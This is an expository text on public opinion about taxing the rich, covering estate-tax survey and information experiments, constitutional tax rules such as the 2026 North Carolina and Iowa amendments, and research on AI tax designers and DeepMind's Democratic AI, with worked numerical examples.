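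The comparison may also not isolate the effect of direct democracy, because cantons chose their own rules. Cantons whose residents distrusted government may have chosen both stronger direct democracy and lower taxes, in which case changing the rules alone might have little effect. The results are better evidence that direct democracy can coexist with low taxes on the rich than that it causes them. Even coexistence is hard to reconcile with the nineteenth-century fear that voters would use the ballot to take as much as they could from the rich.

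## Majority support for tax cuts that benefit few voters

In 2002, about 70% of Americans wanted to abolish the federal estate tax, a tax on large fortunes that people leave when they die. Only about 2% of estates were large enough to owe it. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so fear that the rich would move away is a weaker explanation here than in Switzerland and California, where it may be part of why voters rejected taxes on large fortunes.

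The share of estates that owe the tax has since become much smaller. In 2001 a person could leave $675,000 free of tax. By 2011 the exemption was $5 million, and only about 0.1% of estates paid, according to *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015). In recent years the tax has applied to one or two in every thousand deaths.

### Judging the tax by one's own burden

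Bartels (2003), in *Homer Gets a Tax Cut*, analysed a national survey in which 1,346 people gave their views on the estate tax just after the 2002 elections. Repeal had the support of 66% of those with family incomes below $50,000 and 68% of those who said that the rich paid too little in federal income tax. Support was still 66% among the 146 people who had lower incomes, wanted more public spending, regretted that inequality had grown, blamed government policy for some of it and thought the rich paid too little.

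People's views of their own taxes predicted their support for repeal better than their views of rich people's taxes did. Bartels put opinions on a scale from −1 (strongly against repeal) to +1 (strongly in favour) and controlled for party, ideology, income and views on spending. People who thought their own taxes were too high scored 0.32 higher than those who thought them about right. The equivalent gap for views of rich people's taxes was only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. He estimated that people's views of their own taxes, which he called "misplaced self-interest", accounted for about a third of the net support for repeal. In the published version of the paper, Bartels (2005) concluded that most Americans cared about inequality but failed to connect it with tax policy.

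The evidence for misplaced self-interest is indirect, because the survey didn't ask people whether they expected to gain from repeal. Bartels also reported that people's views of their own taxes mattered most among those with low incomes, who had the least to gain. But the margins of error are too wide to be sure of that difference.

### The dispute over ignorance

Bartels also studied support for the income tax cuts that Congress passed in 2001, which gave the largest benefits to the rich. Survey interviewers had rated how well informed each respondent was about politics. Bartels estimated that, among people with an opinion, almost all of the least informed supported the cuts, while the best informed were evenly divided. He attributed the strong support to "simple ignorance".

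Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2006) replied in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant?"*, which a journal published the next year. They examined the same data separately for each party. Among Democrats, support fell from 54% of those rated average or lower on how informed they were to 35% of those rated highest. Among Republicans, it rose from 89% to 96%. Well-informed Democrats and Republicans therefore disagreed more than less-informed ones, which Bartels had missed by assuming that information affects everyone in the same way. Lupia and colleagues added that a person can dislike inequality and still support a tax cut she expects to help the economy, and that she might have preferred a more equal tax cut if anyone had offered one.

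Bartels (2007), in *Homer Gets a Warm Hug*, answered that both analyses imply that a fully informed public would have been "lukewarm, at best". This depends on how far the interviewers' ratings can be trusted. If everyone in each party had answered like its best-rated members, 67% of party supporters would have backed the cuts, compared with the 69% who did. But errors in the ratings hide part of the effect of information. The estimates by Lupia and colleagues that correct for these errors imply that party supporters as a whole would have scored only about 0.1 or 0.2 on the scale from −1 to +1, which is still slight support. Bartels's answer is therefore defensible, but it relies on a large statistical correction.

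The reply did not address the estate tax, where Bartels himself found that better-informed people were no less likely to favour repeal. Information again seemed to divide people by their view of inequality. Among those who regretted growing inequality, the least informed mostly favoured repeal and the best informed were evenly split. Among everyone else, the best informed were overwhelmingly in favour. However, people can know a lot about politics without knowing who pays a particular tax, and ignorance of who pays the estate tax was widespread.

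### Mistaken beliefs about who pays

In 2003, the broadcaster NPR, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard's Kennedy School surveyed Americans about taxes. Forty-nine percent of respondents thought that most families had to pay the estate tax when someone died, and another 18% did not know. Among supporters of repeal, who were given a list of possible reasons for their view, 62% agreed that the tax "affects too many people".

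Slemrod (2006), in *The Role of Misconceptions in Support for Regressive Tax Reform*, used a survey of tax attitudes to study a related mistake. Many people believed the existing income tax took a larger share of low incomes than of high ones, so they expected high earners to pay more under a flat tax or a national sales tax. This belief was strongly associated with support for both reforms. A similar misconception explained some of the support for ending the estate tax. These are correlations, and people who already dislike a tax may be quicker to believe it falls on ordinary families.

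The 2003 survey also asked people whether they would abolish the estate tax if it applied only above a certain threshold. Before hearing any threshold, 57% favoured repeal and about 16% opposed it. The table is calculated from the answers Bartels reports, with the remaining 15% giving no opinion.

| Tax applies only to estates of at least | Would keep the tax | Would still abolish it |
|---|---|---|
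| $1 million | 41% | 44% |
| $5 million | 52% | 33% |
| $25 million | 59% | 26% |

The first row describes existing law, since the exemption in 2003 was $1 million. Mentioning that exemption cut the lead for repeal from about 41 points to 3. The questions may have exaggerated the drop by presenting the exemption as a concession and by pressing people who had first said they did not know. Even so, the result depended on the alternative, as it does for any agenda setter's proposal. The answers suggest that repeal could beat the existing tax in a vote but lose to a tax with a $5 million exemption.

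### The hope of becoming rich

In a 1999 Newsweek poll that Bartels cites, only 1% of Americans called themselves wealthy, but another 41% thought they were at least somewhat likely to become wealthy. In the 2003 survey, 69% of those who supported repealing the estate tax agreed that it might affect them someday.

Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok showed in *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution* (2001) that hopes of upward mobility can make it rational for people with below-average incomes to oppose redistribution. Not everyone can rationally expect an above-average income, but a majority can if expected future income is a concave function of present income. In that case, each extra dollar of present income adds less to expected future income than the one before.

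Suppose the five households with incomes of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150 thousand expect future incomes of 40, 53, 64, 69 and 74 thousand. The mean is 60 thousand in both periods. The household on 40 thousand is below the mean now but expects to be above it, so it would join the two richer households in voting against a lasting flat tax. If each household instead expected 30 thousand plus half its present income, the household on 40 thousand would expect 50 thousand, which is more than it has now but still below the mean, so it would still want the tax.

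Future incomes can still be very unequal, because luck will push some households far above or below what they expected. In an example that Bénabou and Ok calibrated to the United States, three quarters of families had below-average incomes, yet two thirds had expected future incomes above the average. The result also requires that the tax will last and that households are not too averse to risk, since a cautious household might want the tax as insurance in case its income turns out lower than it hoped.

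This theory fits a broad income tax much better than the estate tax. If the government shares the revenue equally, a household expects to lose from the estate tax only if its expected payment is higher than average. Few estates pay the tax, so only households with an unusually good chance of leaving a very large fortune can rationally expect to lose from it. The 41% in the Newsweek poll were probably too optimistic, or had a much lower standard of wealth in mind.

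### Moral objections and organised campaigns

In the 2003 survey, 92% of those who supported repeal agreed that the money had already been taxed once, making this the most popular reason. Someone who thinks double taxation is wrong may oppose the estate tax even if she knows that only the very rich pay it. But large estates often include gains in the value of shares or property that nobody has paid income tax on, so this objection also depends partly on facts. Because the survey supplied the reasons, some people may have agreed with an argument that had not influenced them.

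Experiments in *Why Tax Policy Does Not Respond to Rising Inequality* suggest that appeals to equal treatment reduce support for progressive taxation. This makes it more plausible that moral views affect people's tax preferences, though the finding is about progressive taxes in general, not objections to taxing death or family gifts.

Organised campaigns spread the moral and practical objections. In *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (2005), Michael Graetz and Ian Shapiro describe how wealthy families, business groups and conservative activists built a coalition in the 1990s to repeal the estate tax. The coalition called it a "death tax" and told stories about family farms and small businesses, while supporters of the tax were slow to respond. In 2001 Congress voted to phase out the tax and repeal it fully for 2010 only.

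Calling the estate tax a "death tax" seems to have had a modest effect. In the 2002 survey, support for repeal was 71% when the question said "death tax" and 68% when it said "estate tax". In the 2003 survey, the figures were 60% and 54%. Campaigners may still have influenced opinion through years of stories, an effect that changing one question's wording cannot reproduce. But such taxes were already unpopular in at least one state, where Californians had voted to abolish their inheritance tax in 1982. The campaign's larger achievement may have been to make repeal a priority for Congress.

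### An experiment with information

Surveys cannot easily separate these explanations, because people who hold different beliefs also differ in other ways. Kuziemko and colleagues therefore gave information to a randomly chosen group. They recruited about 4,000 Americans online in 2011 and 2012 and paid each $1.50 for a survey of about 15 minutes. Roughly half first saw where their household stood in the income distribution and what it would have earned if all incomes had grown equally since 1980. They also saw a chart linking high top tax rates with faster growth and a slide explaining that only the largest 0.1% of estates paid the estate tax. The table compares their answers with those of people who saw none of this.

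| View | Without the information | Change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | +10 points |
| Raise the estate tax | 17% | +36 points |
| Raise income taxes on millionaires | 74% | +5 points |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69% | +3 points |
| Preferred average tax rate on the richest 1% | 30.2% | +0.9 points |

Support for food stamps and for tax credits for low earners did not rise significantly, and distrust of the government may be one reason. The information made people more worried about inequality but less likely to trust the government. In a follow-up experiment, questions that lowered this trust also lowered support for most programmes that help the poor.

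The estate tax slide included a picture of a mansion and said the tax could help "level the playing field". To test whether information about who pays the tax was enough to change people's views, Kuziemko and colleagues showed one new group only the slide and another group four neutral sentences with that information. The slide raised support for a higher estate tax by 29 percentage points, from 21%, and the neutral sentences raised it by 11 points.

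Yet people learned the fact at least as well from the neutral sentences. The share who knew how few estates paid the tax rose by about 38 points with the neutral sentences and 32 points with the slide. So roughly three in ten of those who learned the fact from the neutral version changed their minds about raising the tax. The rest of the slide's effect must have come from something other than the number, such as the picture or the appeal to fairness. This is evidence that mistaken beliefs alone don't explain opinion on the estate tax.

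Part of the effect seems to last. When Kuziemko and colleagues contacted participants again a month after one round of the main experiment, the effect among the 145 who responded had fallen from 34 points to 20. That group is small, and the original participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general. People who saw the information were also more likely to drop out, although the researchers found that this could not account for the main results.

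Other experiments have found similar effects. Sides (2011), cited by Kuziemko and colleagues, found that telling people how few estates paid the tax greatly reduced support for repeal. In Sweden, which had abolished its inheritance tax, Spencer Bastani and Daniel Waldenström (2021) found that information about the importance of inherited wealth raised support for taxing inheritances. Emanuele Ciani and colleagues (2021) reviewed survey experiments for the OECD and found that information about inequality usually changes perceptions and concerns much more than demand for redistribution. The estate tax is thus an exception, probably because people start with such mistaken beliefs about it.

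### The 2025 exemption and an unpopular tax act

In 2025, Congress raised the estate tax exemption to $15 million per person from 2026, indexed to inflation and with no expiry date. Under the previous law, the exemption would have fallen to about $7 million. At the 40% tax rate, the change could save the heirs of a large estate about $3.2 million, but very few families have estates that large.

The act as a whole was unpopular. In a KFF poll from June 2025, shortly before it passed, 64% of adults viewed it unfavourably and 35% favourably. In a Pew Research Center survey in August, 46% disapproved, 32% approved and many were unsure. In 2002, by contrast, supporters of the 2001 tax cuts outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, though about 40% of people said they had not thought about the cuts.

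Tax cuts that mainly benefit the rich do not always win public support. The 2025 act included spending cuts that made the cost to poorer people easy to see, while the 2001 cuts left later governments to decide who would pay for them. Opinion had also become more divided by party by 2025, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of visible costs. Views of the whole 2025 act also do not show what people thought of its estate tax exemption, which was a small part of the bill.

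### Which vote counts

If voters had been asked in 2003 whether to repeal the estate tax, they might have backed repeal by a wide margin or split almost evenly, depending on whether the ballot mentioned the existing $1 million exemption.

The case for preferring the informed vote is strongest for people who want to repeal the tax on inheritances because they think most families pay it, since learning that most don't would remove their reason. Someone who objects to any tax on inheritances would still have a reason to support repeal after learning this, and her vote is just as genuine.

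Whoever chooses what to tell voters can also influence their opinions. The mansion slide and the neutral sentences gave the same fact about who pays, but about 50% of people shown the slide favoured a higher estate tax, compared with 32% of those shown the sentences. A plain statement of who would pay and how much, like the chart on Colorado's ballot, is easier to defend than either the slide or telling voters nothing, because people on both sides can check it. But supporters of repeal could fairly ask for another line saying that some of the money has already been taxed, and their opponents could fairly ask for one saying that some of it has not.

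## Choosing tax rules in a constitution

If voters are told plainly who would pay a tax, they can see whether they would pay it. Their votes are then better informed, but the result may still only show how many people expect to gain. Some economists have therefore studied constitutional choice, in which people vote on lasting rules that limit or fix later tax decisions, rather than on this year's taxes. The rules last so long that voters cannot tell whether they will gain from them.

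In *The Power to Tax*, Buchanan and Brennan (1980) compare choosing tax rules in a constitution to agreeing on the rules of a game. A tennis player whose shot has just hit the net may wish the net were lower. Before the match, she had no reason to want a lower net, because it would help her opponent as often as it helped her.

### How large a majority to require

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) asked which voting rule a self-interested person would choose if she could not predict her place in later votes. She would expect to win some votes and lose others, so she would have no reason to favour the rich or the poor and would do best with a rule that suits an average participant.

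Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes two costs. If a decision needs more votes, other people are less likely to impose something on her that she dislikes. But agreement also takes more time and bargaining, and near unanimity it may become impossible, because each person can hold out for a better deal. She should choose the number of votes *k* that minimises:

expected cost of being outvoted(*k*) + expected cost of reaching agreement(*k*)

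Suppose every decision the five households make passes with exactly the votes required, and each household is equally likely to be on the losing side. If the rule requires three votes, a household loses two times in five. The table adds invented costs of reaching agreement, in thousands per household.

| Votes required | Cost of reaching agreement | Total if being outvoted costs 10 | Total if being outvoted costs 20 |
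|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The best rule requires three votes when being outvoted costs 10 thousand, and four when it costs 20 thousand. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a simple majority has no special status, and that people would want larger majorities for decisions that threaten their property.

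A vote on voting rules needs its own voting rule, which must also be chosen, and so on without end. Buchanan and Tullock stopped this regress by assuming that everyone must agree at the constitutional stage. They thought agreement was likely at that stage because nobody would know whom a rule would favour.

### The tax rate an uncertain voter would choose

The same uncertainty can determine which tax rate a voter chooses. Suppose she has an equal chance of becoming any of the five households and must choose a flat tax before learning which. With the loss formula used earlier, her expected income is 60 × (1 − *t*²/2) thousand. If she cares only about expected income, she chooses a rate of zero, for the same reason that vote-seeking parties did when every group had equal weight.

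Her choice changes if an extra thousand is worth more to her when she is poor. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that an impartial person would imagine having an equal chance of being anyone and choose the policy with the highest average wellbeing. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their place in society, without knowing the odds of ending up in any particular place. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that they would accept only inequalities that help the worst-off group. The table applies these ideas to the five households, with incomes in thousands.

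| What the voter maximises | Rate she chooses | Average income | Poorest household's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 0% | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Average of the logarithm of income | 29% | 57.5 | 29.1 |
| Average of −1/income (more cautious) | 41% | 55.1 | 31.3 |
| Income of the poorest household | 67% | 46.7 | 33.3 |

The last row only illustrates Rawls's reasoning, because he was writing about a society's institutions as a whole. Voters who are equally ignorant of their future choose impartially, but they can still choose any rate from zero to two thirds, depending on how they treat risk.

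Buchanan and Tullock also accepted that uncertainty justifies some redistribution. In *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, they call this redistribution "income insurance", which private companies could not sell because people can affect their own incomes. But they expected later majorities to carry redistribution "too far", meaning further than the same people would have chosen in advance.

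In the example, this depends on the voter's caution. The majority's rate of one third is higher than the 29% in the second row but lower than the 41% in the third. Buchanan and Tullock doubted that a majority free to choose its victims would reliably move money from rich to poor. Restricting the majority to a flat tax with an equal transfer removes that freedom, so their argument may support fixing the form of the tax more strongly than it supports limiting the rate.

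### Limiting a government that wants revenue

In *Towards a tax constitution for Leviathan* (1977) and their later book, Brennan and Buchanan assumed that a government raises as much revenue as it can, and that voters have little control over it once they have adopted the constitution. Under these assumptions, a broad tax base is dangerous because it lets the government take more. Tax economists usually take the revenue a government needs as given, and recommend taxing as many kinds of income and spending as possible so that the rate can be low and people have few untaxed options to switch to.

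Suppose each household has an income of 60 thousand, and taxing any part of it at rate *t* shrinks that part by the share *t*. Revenue per household is then *t* × (1 − *t*) × 60 thousand, which peaks at 15 thousand when the rate is 50%. If the constitution allows taxes on only half of that income, the government can raise at most 7.5 thousand per household.

If citizens want to spend 7.5 thousand, the narrow base protects them even from a government that raises as much revenue as it can. But a government that wanted only 7.5 thousand could raise it by taxing the full base at about 15%. The loss from discouraged work would then be about 0.6 thousand per household, compared with 3.75 thousand from a 50% tax on the narrow base. The limit therefore insures citizens against a government that would overtax them, but it costs each household about 3 thousand if the government turns out to be moderate.

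A voter behind the veil might also become one of the officials who spend the money, so if she cared only about averages, she might not mind a greedy government. Brennan and Buchanan answer that most people dislike such a gamble, that taxes waste resources, and that people would waste still more fighting over who governs. They describe their tax limits as protection against the worst outcomes. Rawls's argument is similarly cautious, but about bad luck rather than bad government.

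A government that wanted the most revenue would charge high rates on the first part of a person's income and lower rates on the rest, so that she kept earning. Brennan and Buchanan therefore thought that a ban on regressive rates could help restrain such a government. Their argument does not favor low taxes on the rich in particular.

Apolte (2007) argues in *Why Brennan and Buchanan are wrong (after all)* that Brennan and Buchanan's policy conclusions hold only under extremely unrealistic assumptions and reverse under more realistic ones. Their assumption about voters looks too strong for American states, because citizens in Colorado, Washington and California voted directly on income taxes in 2026, long after those states adopted their constitutions.

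### Voters who know roughly where they stand

Real voters can partly predict their future incomes. Suppose each household has a 50% chance of keeping its present income, and otherwise gets one of the five incomes at random. The table shows the rate each would choose for a lasting flat tax. The first column of rates is for households that simply want the most income, and the other two are for households whose wellbeing is the logarithm of income.

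| Present income | Certain of its future | Half certain | Completely uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 49% | 29% |
| 30 | 50% | 39% | 29% |
| 40 | 33% | 31% | 29% |
| 60 | 0% | 18% | 29% |
| 150 | 0% | 0% | 29% |

Half certainty brings the middle households' preferred tax rates closer together, but the richest household still wants no tax and the poorest wants almost 50%, so a unanimous decision would be very unlikely. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that their theory has little relevance where sharp divisions between classes or ethnic groups let people predict who will win. They thought some mobility between groups would be enough to avoid this problem, which seems optimistic for taxes on very high incomes.

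### North Carolina and Iowa

Voters in two states adopted constitutional limits on income taxes in November 2026. North Carolina cut the highest income tax rate its constitution allows from 7% to 3.5%, by an unofficial count of 2,529,381 votes to 1,556,525 (Public Radio East, *North Carolina voters approve three constitutional amendments*, 2026). Iowa now requires the approval of two thirds of the members of each legislative chamber to raise income tax rates or create a new tax on income. Neither amendment changed anyone's current tax.

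The final Senate votes on both measures followed party lines, with Republicans in favour. Voters divided differently, at least in North Carolina. Democrats mostly won the same election, according to WFAE's *NC voters went blue, but they gave the GOP 3 big wins* (2026), so some people must have supported both Democrats and the cap. Voters may want protection from future legislators whichever party they prefer. The wording of the ballot question may also have helped the cap. It asked whether to keep the rate from rising above 3.5% and, as given in WFAE's *Statewide Referenda* (2026), did not mention the existing 7% limit.

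Voters seem less willing to limit themselves. On the same day, Utah voters rejected a proposal to require 60% of the vote for citizens' initiatives that raise taxes, as KPCW's *Utah voters reject Amendment B* (2026) reports. However, that campaign was also about a long dispute over electoral districts.

### Effects on progressivity and revenue

North Carolina's earlier 7% limit on the income tax rate had little visible effect. The rate was already 3.99% while that limit was in force, so the limit cannot have forced it down that far. The new limit of 3.5% leaves almost no room for an increase. Under existing law the rate falls to 3.49% in 2027, and Vaughan notes in *NC voters passed new income tax cap and property tax limit* that legislators could then raise it by only 0.01 percentage points. That increase would add $100 a year to the tax on a taxable income of $1 million.

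The cap does not require a flat tax. Legislators could still make the tax more progressive by taxing low incomes less, but they could not recover the lost revenue from high incomes. A top rate like Washington's 9.9% would need another constitutional amendment.

Opponents in both states predicted a shift to sales taxes, which the new rules do not limit. Suppose the five households must together pay another 6 thousand. An extra 2% tax on all income would take 0.4 thousand from the poorest and 3 thousand from the richest. A 3% sales tax would raise the same amount if their taxable spending is 20, 28, 34, 43 and 75 thousand, but it would take 0.6 thousand from the poorest and 2.25 thousand from the richest. Brennan and Buchanan's model also implies this shift, since a government that wants revenue will turn to whatever taxes the constitution does not limit.

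Supporters of Iowa's amendment rejected the prediction and said the state could control its spending instead. The evidence does not settle the dispute. Iowa Public Radio's *Election Results* (2026) cites a finding by CBPP, a progressive research group, that states with and without supermajority rules tend to have similar levels of taxation. But two states can collect the same amount of tax from very different people, so this finding cannot show whether the rules make taxes less progressive.

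States with these rules may also have ways to bypass them. Ten of the 15 states that required a supermajority for income tax increases in 2025 let citizens put proposals on the ballot. California and Colorado are among the 15, and voters approved their high top rates. Iowans cannot propose ballot measures, so the same rule may restrict taxes more there.

Iowa's rule also applies only to increases in the income tax, so a simple majority can still cut it. A column in Cityview (2026) criticised this asymmetry. Suppose four of the five households must agree to raise their flat tax, but a majority of those voting can cut it. If the two poorest miss a vote, the two richest form a majority of those voting and can cut the rate from one third to zero. When all five vote again, three want the old rate back, but restoring it requires four.

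Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning does not obviously justify requiring a larger majority to raise taxes than to cut them, because a person who loses a public service after a tax cut is also harmed by other people's decision. Defenders could reply that taking someone's income should require more agreement than leaving it with her, but that is a moral claim about property, and a voter who did not know her future income might reject it.

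### Objections to lasting rules

About 56% of voters supported Iowa's two-thirds rule for tax increases, according to Keller in *Iowa voters approved Amendment 1*. In the final legislative vote, 57 of 100 representatives and 32 of 50 senators supported it, while a tax increase now needs 67 and 34. A bare majority can therefore protect its preferred taxes from a larger majority later. Riker described this kind of fight over rules.

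Constitutional amendments are harder to pass than ordinary laws. North Carolina requires a three-fifths vote in each chamber and then a popular vote, while Iowa requires approval by two successive legislatures before the popular vote. These hurdles encourage wider agreement, but voters can still judge whether they would gain from a tax rule. If the rule took effect only after 20 years, they might find this harder to predict from their present incomes.

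Lasting rules also bind people who never voted on them. One supporter of Iowa's amendment said, "Something like this will outlive all of us." The election that approved North Carolina's cap also gave Democrats control of the state House, but the new legislature cannot raise the income tax appreciably even if both parties agree to.

Binding later governments is sometimes useful. A government can encourage people to save and then tax the savings once it is too late for them to change their minds, so a constitutional ban on retroactive taxes may benefit almost everyone. This does not justify a ceiling on all future rates. Later voters can also repeal a rule. In Iowa, where tax increases require a two-thirds vote, 17 senators can block an increase but cannot stop a simple majority from starting to repeal the requirement. Repeal would take years, however, which is a serious problem in a recession.

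Rules can also become outdated. If the richest of the five households came to earn 250 thousand instead of 150 thousand, the uncertain voter with logarithmic wellbeing would choose a rate of 40% instead of 29%, but a constitution that had fixed the rate at 29% would keep it there. A rule could adjust with incomes or prices, as the threshold of Massachusetts's surtax does, but the people writing it would have to predict which changes will matter.

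Sunset clauses deal with unexpected changes by giving a rule an expiry date. California's higher top tax rates had one. Marsden reports that voters approved the rates in 2012, extended them in 2016 and made them permanent in 2026. In the two later votes, they could judge a tax they had already lived with. But an approaching expiry date also gives power to whoever drafts the renewal, as it did with the 2017 federal tax cuts.

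Periodic review avoids that problem by keeping the old rule in force until voters choose another. Iowa asks its voters every ten years whether to call a constitutional convention, but a convention could reopen the whole constitution. A scheduled vote on the tax rule alone would be simpler, though it would still favor whichever rule came first, because that rule's opponents might not agree on a replacement.

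## Putting the objective of an AI tax designer to a vote

A tax rate fixed in a constitution stays the same when incomes change. Voters could instead fix the aim of the tax and let an AI tax designer recalculate the rates as the economy changes. They would vote on a formula, such as one that sets how much weight each household's wellbeing receives, and accept whatever tax follows from it.

### The designers that exist

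Zheng and colleagues tested their designer, the AI Economist, in a simulated economy where four or ten workers collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. The designer has data on the workers' trades but not their skills. It sets a rate for each tax bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. Its objective was either the sum of the workers' wellbeing, each weighted by one divided by pre-tax income, or total output multiplied by a measure of equality. In one version with four workers, the designer scored 8% higher on the first objective and 12% higher on the second than a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates rates from the distribution of incomes and people's responses to taxes.

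In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this research, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) note that the AI Economist chose marginal rates above 50% at every income and up to 80% on lower incomes. They call this policy regressive and doubt it would be politically acceptable. But the equal payments to everyone could still make the tax progressive overall.

Later researchers have tested other tax designers in the same simulated economy. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) reports that its designer achieved a higher product of output and equality than two other learning methods. Karten and colleagues instead used language models as the workers, each with a persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Another language model set the tax rates. In their detailed results for the seven American federal tax brackets,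 the language model's tax raised the welfare score by 93% compared with current rates, while a version of Saez's approach raised it by 114%. They nonetheless claim in their abstract to improve on Saez's solution.

These designers are research prototypes. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy. In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues wrote that the field was largely at the proof-of-concept stage and that its products were not ready for deployment.

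### Democratic AI

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, based mainly at the AI company DeepMind, trained a program to divide shared money in the way that would win the most votes from the people who received it.

Groups of four people played an investment game for ten rounds at a time. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, which was 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a "referee" divided it among the players.

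The program had three main rivals. A strict egalitarian referee gives everyone an equal share. A libertarian referee gives each player 1.6 times what that player contributed. A liberal egalitarian referee pays people in proportion to the fraction of their coins that they contributed. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of her 10 coins, and the others contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the players receive these payouts:

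| Referee | Rich player | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

All three rules had drawbacks. Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, and contributions under that rule fell over time. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in the example gives up 5 coins and gets 3.9 back, so she would do better to contribute nothing. In the experiment, rich players' contributions did not grow under this rule when the others had less.

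Training the program on live voters would have taken too long, so the team first trained neural networks to imitate earlier players. The program tried out rules on these virtual players and learned which rules won votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest rival in simulations. New human players then played under both the program's rule and a rival, and voted on which to use in a final paid game.

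| Rival | Share of votes for the program's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. The program's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. In the two most unequal settings, the program's rule won 47.4% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, a result not reliably different from a tie.

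Maximising votes implies a set of welfare weights, as competition between parties does. Koster and colleagues assumed that a virtual player's vote depended on payouts divided by the coins that player started with. An extra coin therefore raised the chance of winning a player's vote five times as much if the player started with 2 coins as it did for an equally undecided player who started with 10. This is close to the inverse-income weighting in the AI Economist, although here the weighting came from a statistical model of voters rather than being chosen as a moral principle.

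### Majorities and minorities in the simulations

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They suggest adding protections to the program's objective, much as laws protect minorities.

In their game, the rich player had some protection because the others needed her coins. When the rule trained on self-interested simulated players paid out mainly to the three poorer players, rich players soon stopped contributing. This left everyone worse off, and most people voted against the rule. A minority with nothing to withhold lacks this protection. A designer that only counted votes would adopt the opening section's proposal to take 4 thousand from the poorest household and give 1 thousand to each of the other four.

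Karten and colleagues found a similar problem when they let their simulated workers elect the tax planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less wellbeing. The excluded worker did not manage to break up this coalition by offering one of its members a better deal. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of the latest tax. The simulated workers were language models, which may vote differently from people.

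The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) reports no majority cycles when rival rules were matched against each other. But at least three of the four players in each group always had the same number of coins, and so largely the same interests, whereas a cycle requires more varied voters.

### What people could vote on

Voters could leave more or less of the decision to the designer.

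| What voters choose | What the designer does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The tax schedule | Forecasts the effects of each proposal | Majority cycles |
| One number for concern about inequality | Finds the best tax for that number | Voters need a forecast to know what the number means |
| A weight for each group | Finds the best tax for those weights | Majority cycles |
| "Win the most votes" as the objective | Finds a tax that predicted voters like | Hidden weights and weak protection for minorities |
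| Yes or no to a finished proposal | Writes the proposal | Power of whoever set the objective and the fallback |

The second option is the simplest form of a vote on the objective. Suppose the designer maximises a weighted sum of the five households' final incomes, and a household with pre-tax income *y* has the weight:

weight = 1/*y*^λ

Households have equal weight when λ is 0, and the inverse-income weights that Zheng and colleagues and Karten and colleagues used when λ is 1. If the designer can only set a flat tax with an equal transfer, and the tax causes the loss assumed in earlier examples, the designer's best rate is one minus the ratio of weighted mean income to mean income, as it was for vote-seeking parties. A higher λ moves weight towards poorer households, which lowers the weighted mean and raises the tax rate.

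| λ | Weight of the poorest household relative to the richest | Tax rate | Households that like this λ best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 60 and 150 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 22% | None |
| 0.86 | 5.7 | 33% | 40 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 37% | None |
| 1.82 | 39 | 50% | 30 |
| Very large | Very large | Approaches 67% | 20 |

Since the tax rate always rises with λ, voters who foresee the tax have single-peaked preferences over λ. They choose a λ of about 0.86, which gives a rate of one third, the rate that the household with an income of 40 thousand likes best. A direct vote on the rate would have had the same result, so voting on the objective gains nothing on the day of the vote.

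The two votes can have different results once incomes change, because the designer recalculates the rate with the λ that voters elected.

| Change after the vote | Rate from the elected λ | Rate from a new vote |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 33% | 33% |
| The richest household's income doubles to 300 | 53% | 56% |
| The middle household's income rises from 40 to 60 | 33% | 6% |

When the richest household's income doubles, the fixed λ leaves the decisive voter only about 0.02 thousand below her best possible income, whereas a fixed rate of one third would have cost her 2.2 thousand.

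She supported a λ of 0.86 because it gave her the most money, but if λ stays fixed and her own income rises to 60 thousand, it no longer does. If the vote expressed a moral judgement about how much poor households should count, the designer is right to keep the rate at 33%. If it expressed her interests, the old result no longer represents the majority, but the designer cannot tell from the ballots which she meant.

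### Votes on group weights

Voters might want to choose a separate weight for each group. If the designer can set only a flat rate, this adds no cycle, because any set of weights produces a single rate. But a cycle may arise if the designer can choose among the flat, top-rate and middle-band taxes used earlier to illustrate cycles, and people vote on which households' final incomes should count double.

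| Households that count double | Tax the designer chooses | Alternative that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | Middle-band tax | Doubling 150, by 3 votes to 2 |
| 40 and 60 | Top-rate tax | Doubling 20 and 30, by 3 votes to 2 |
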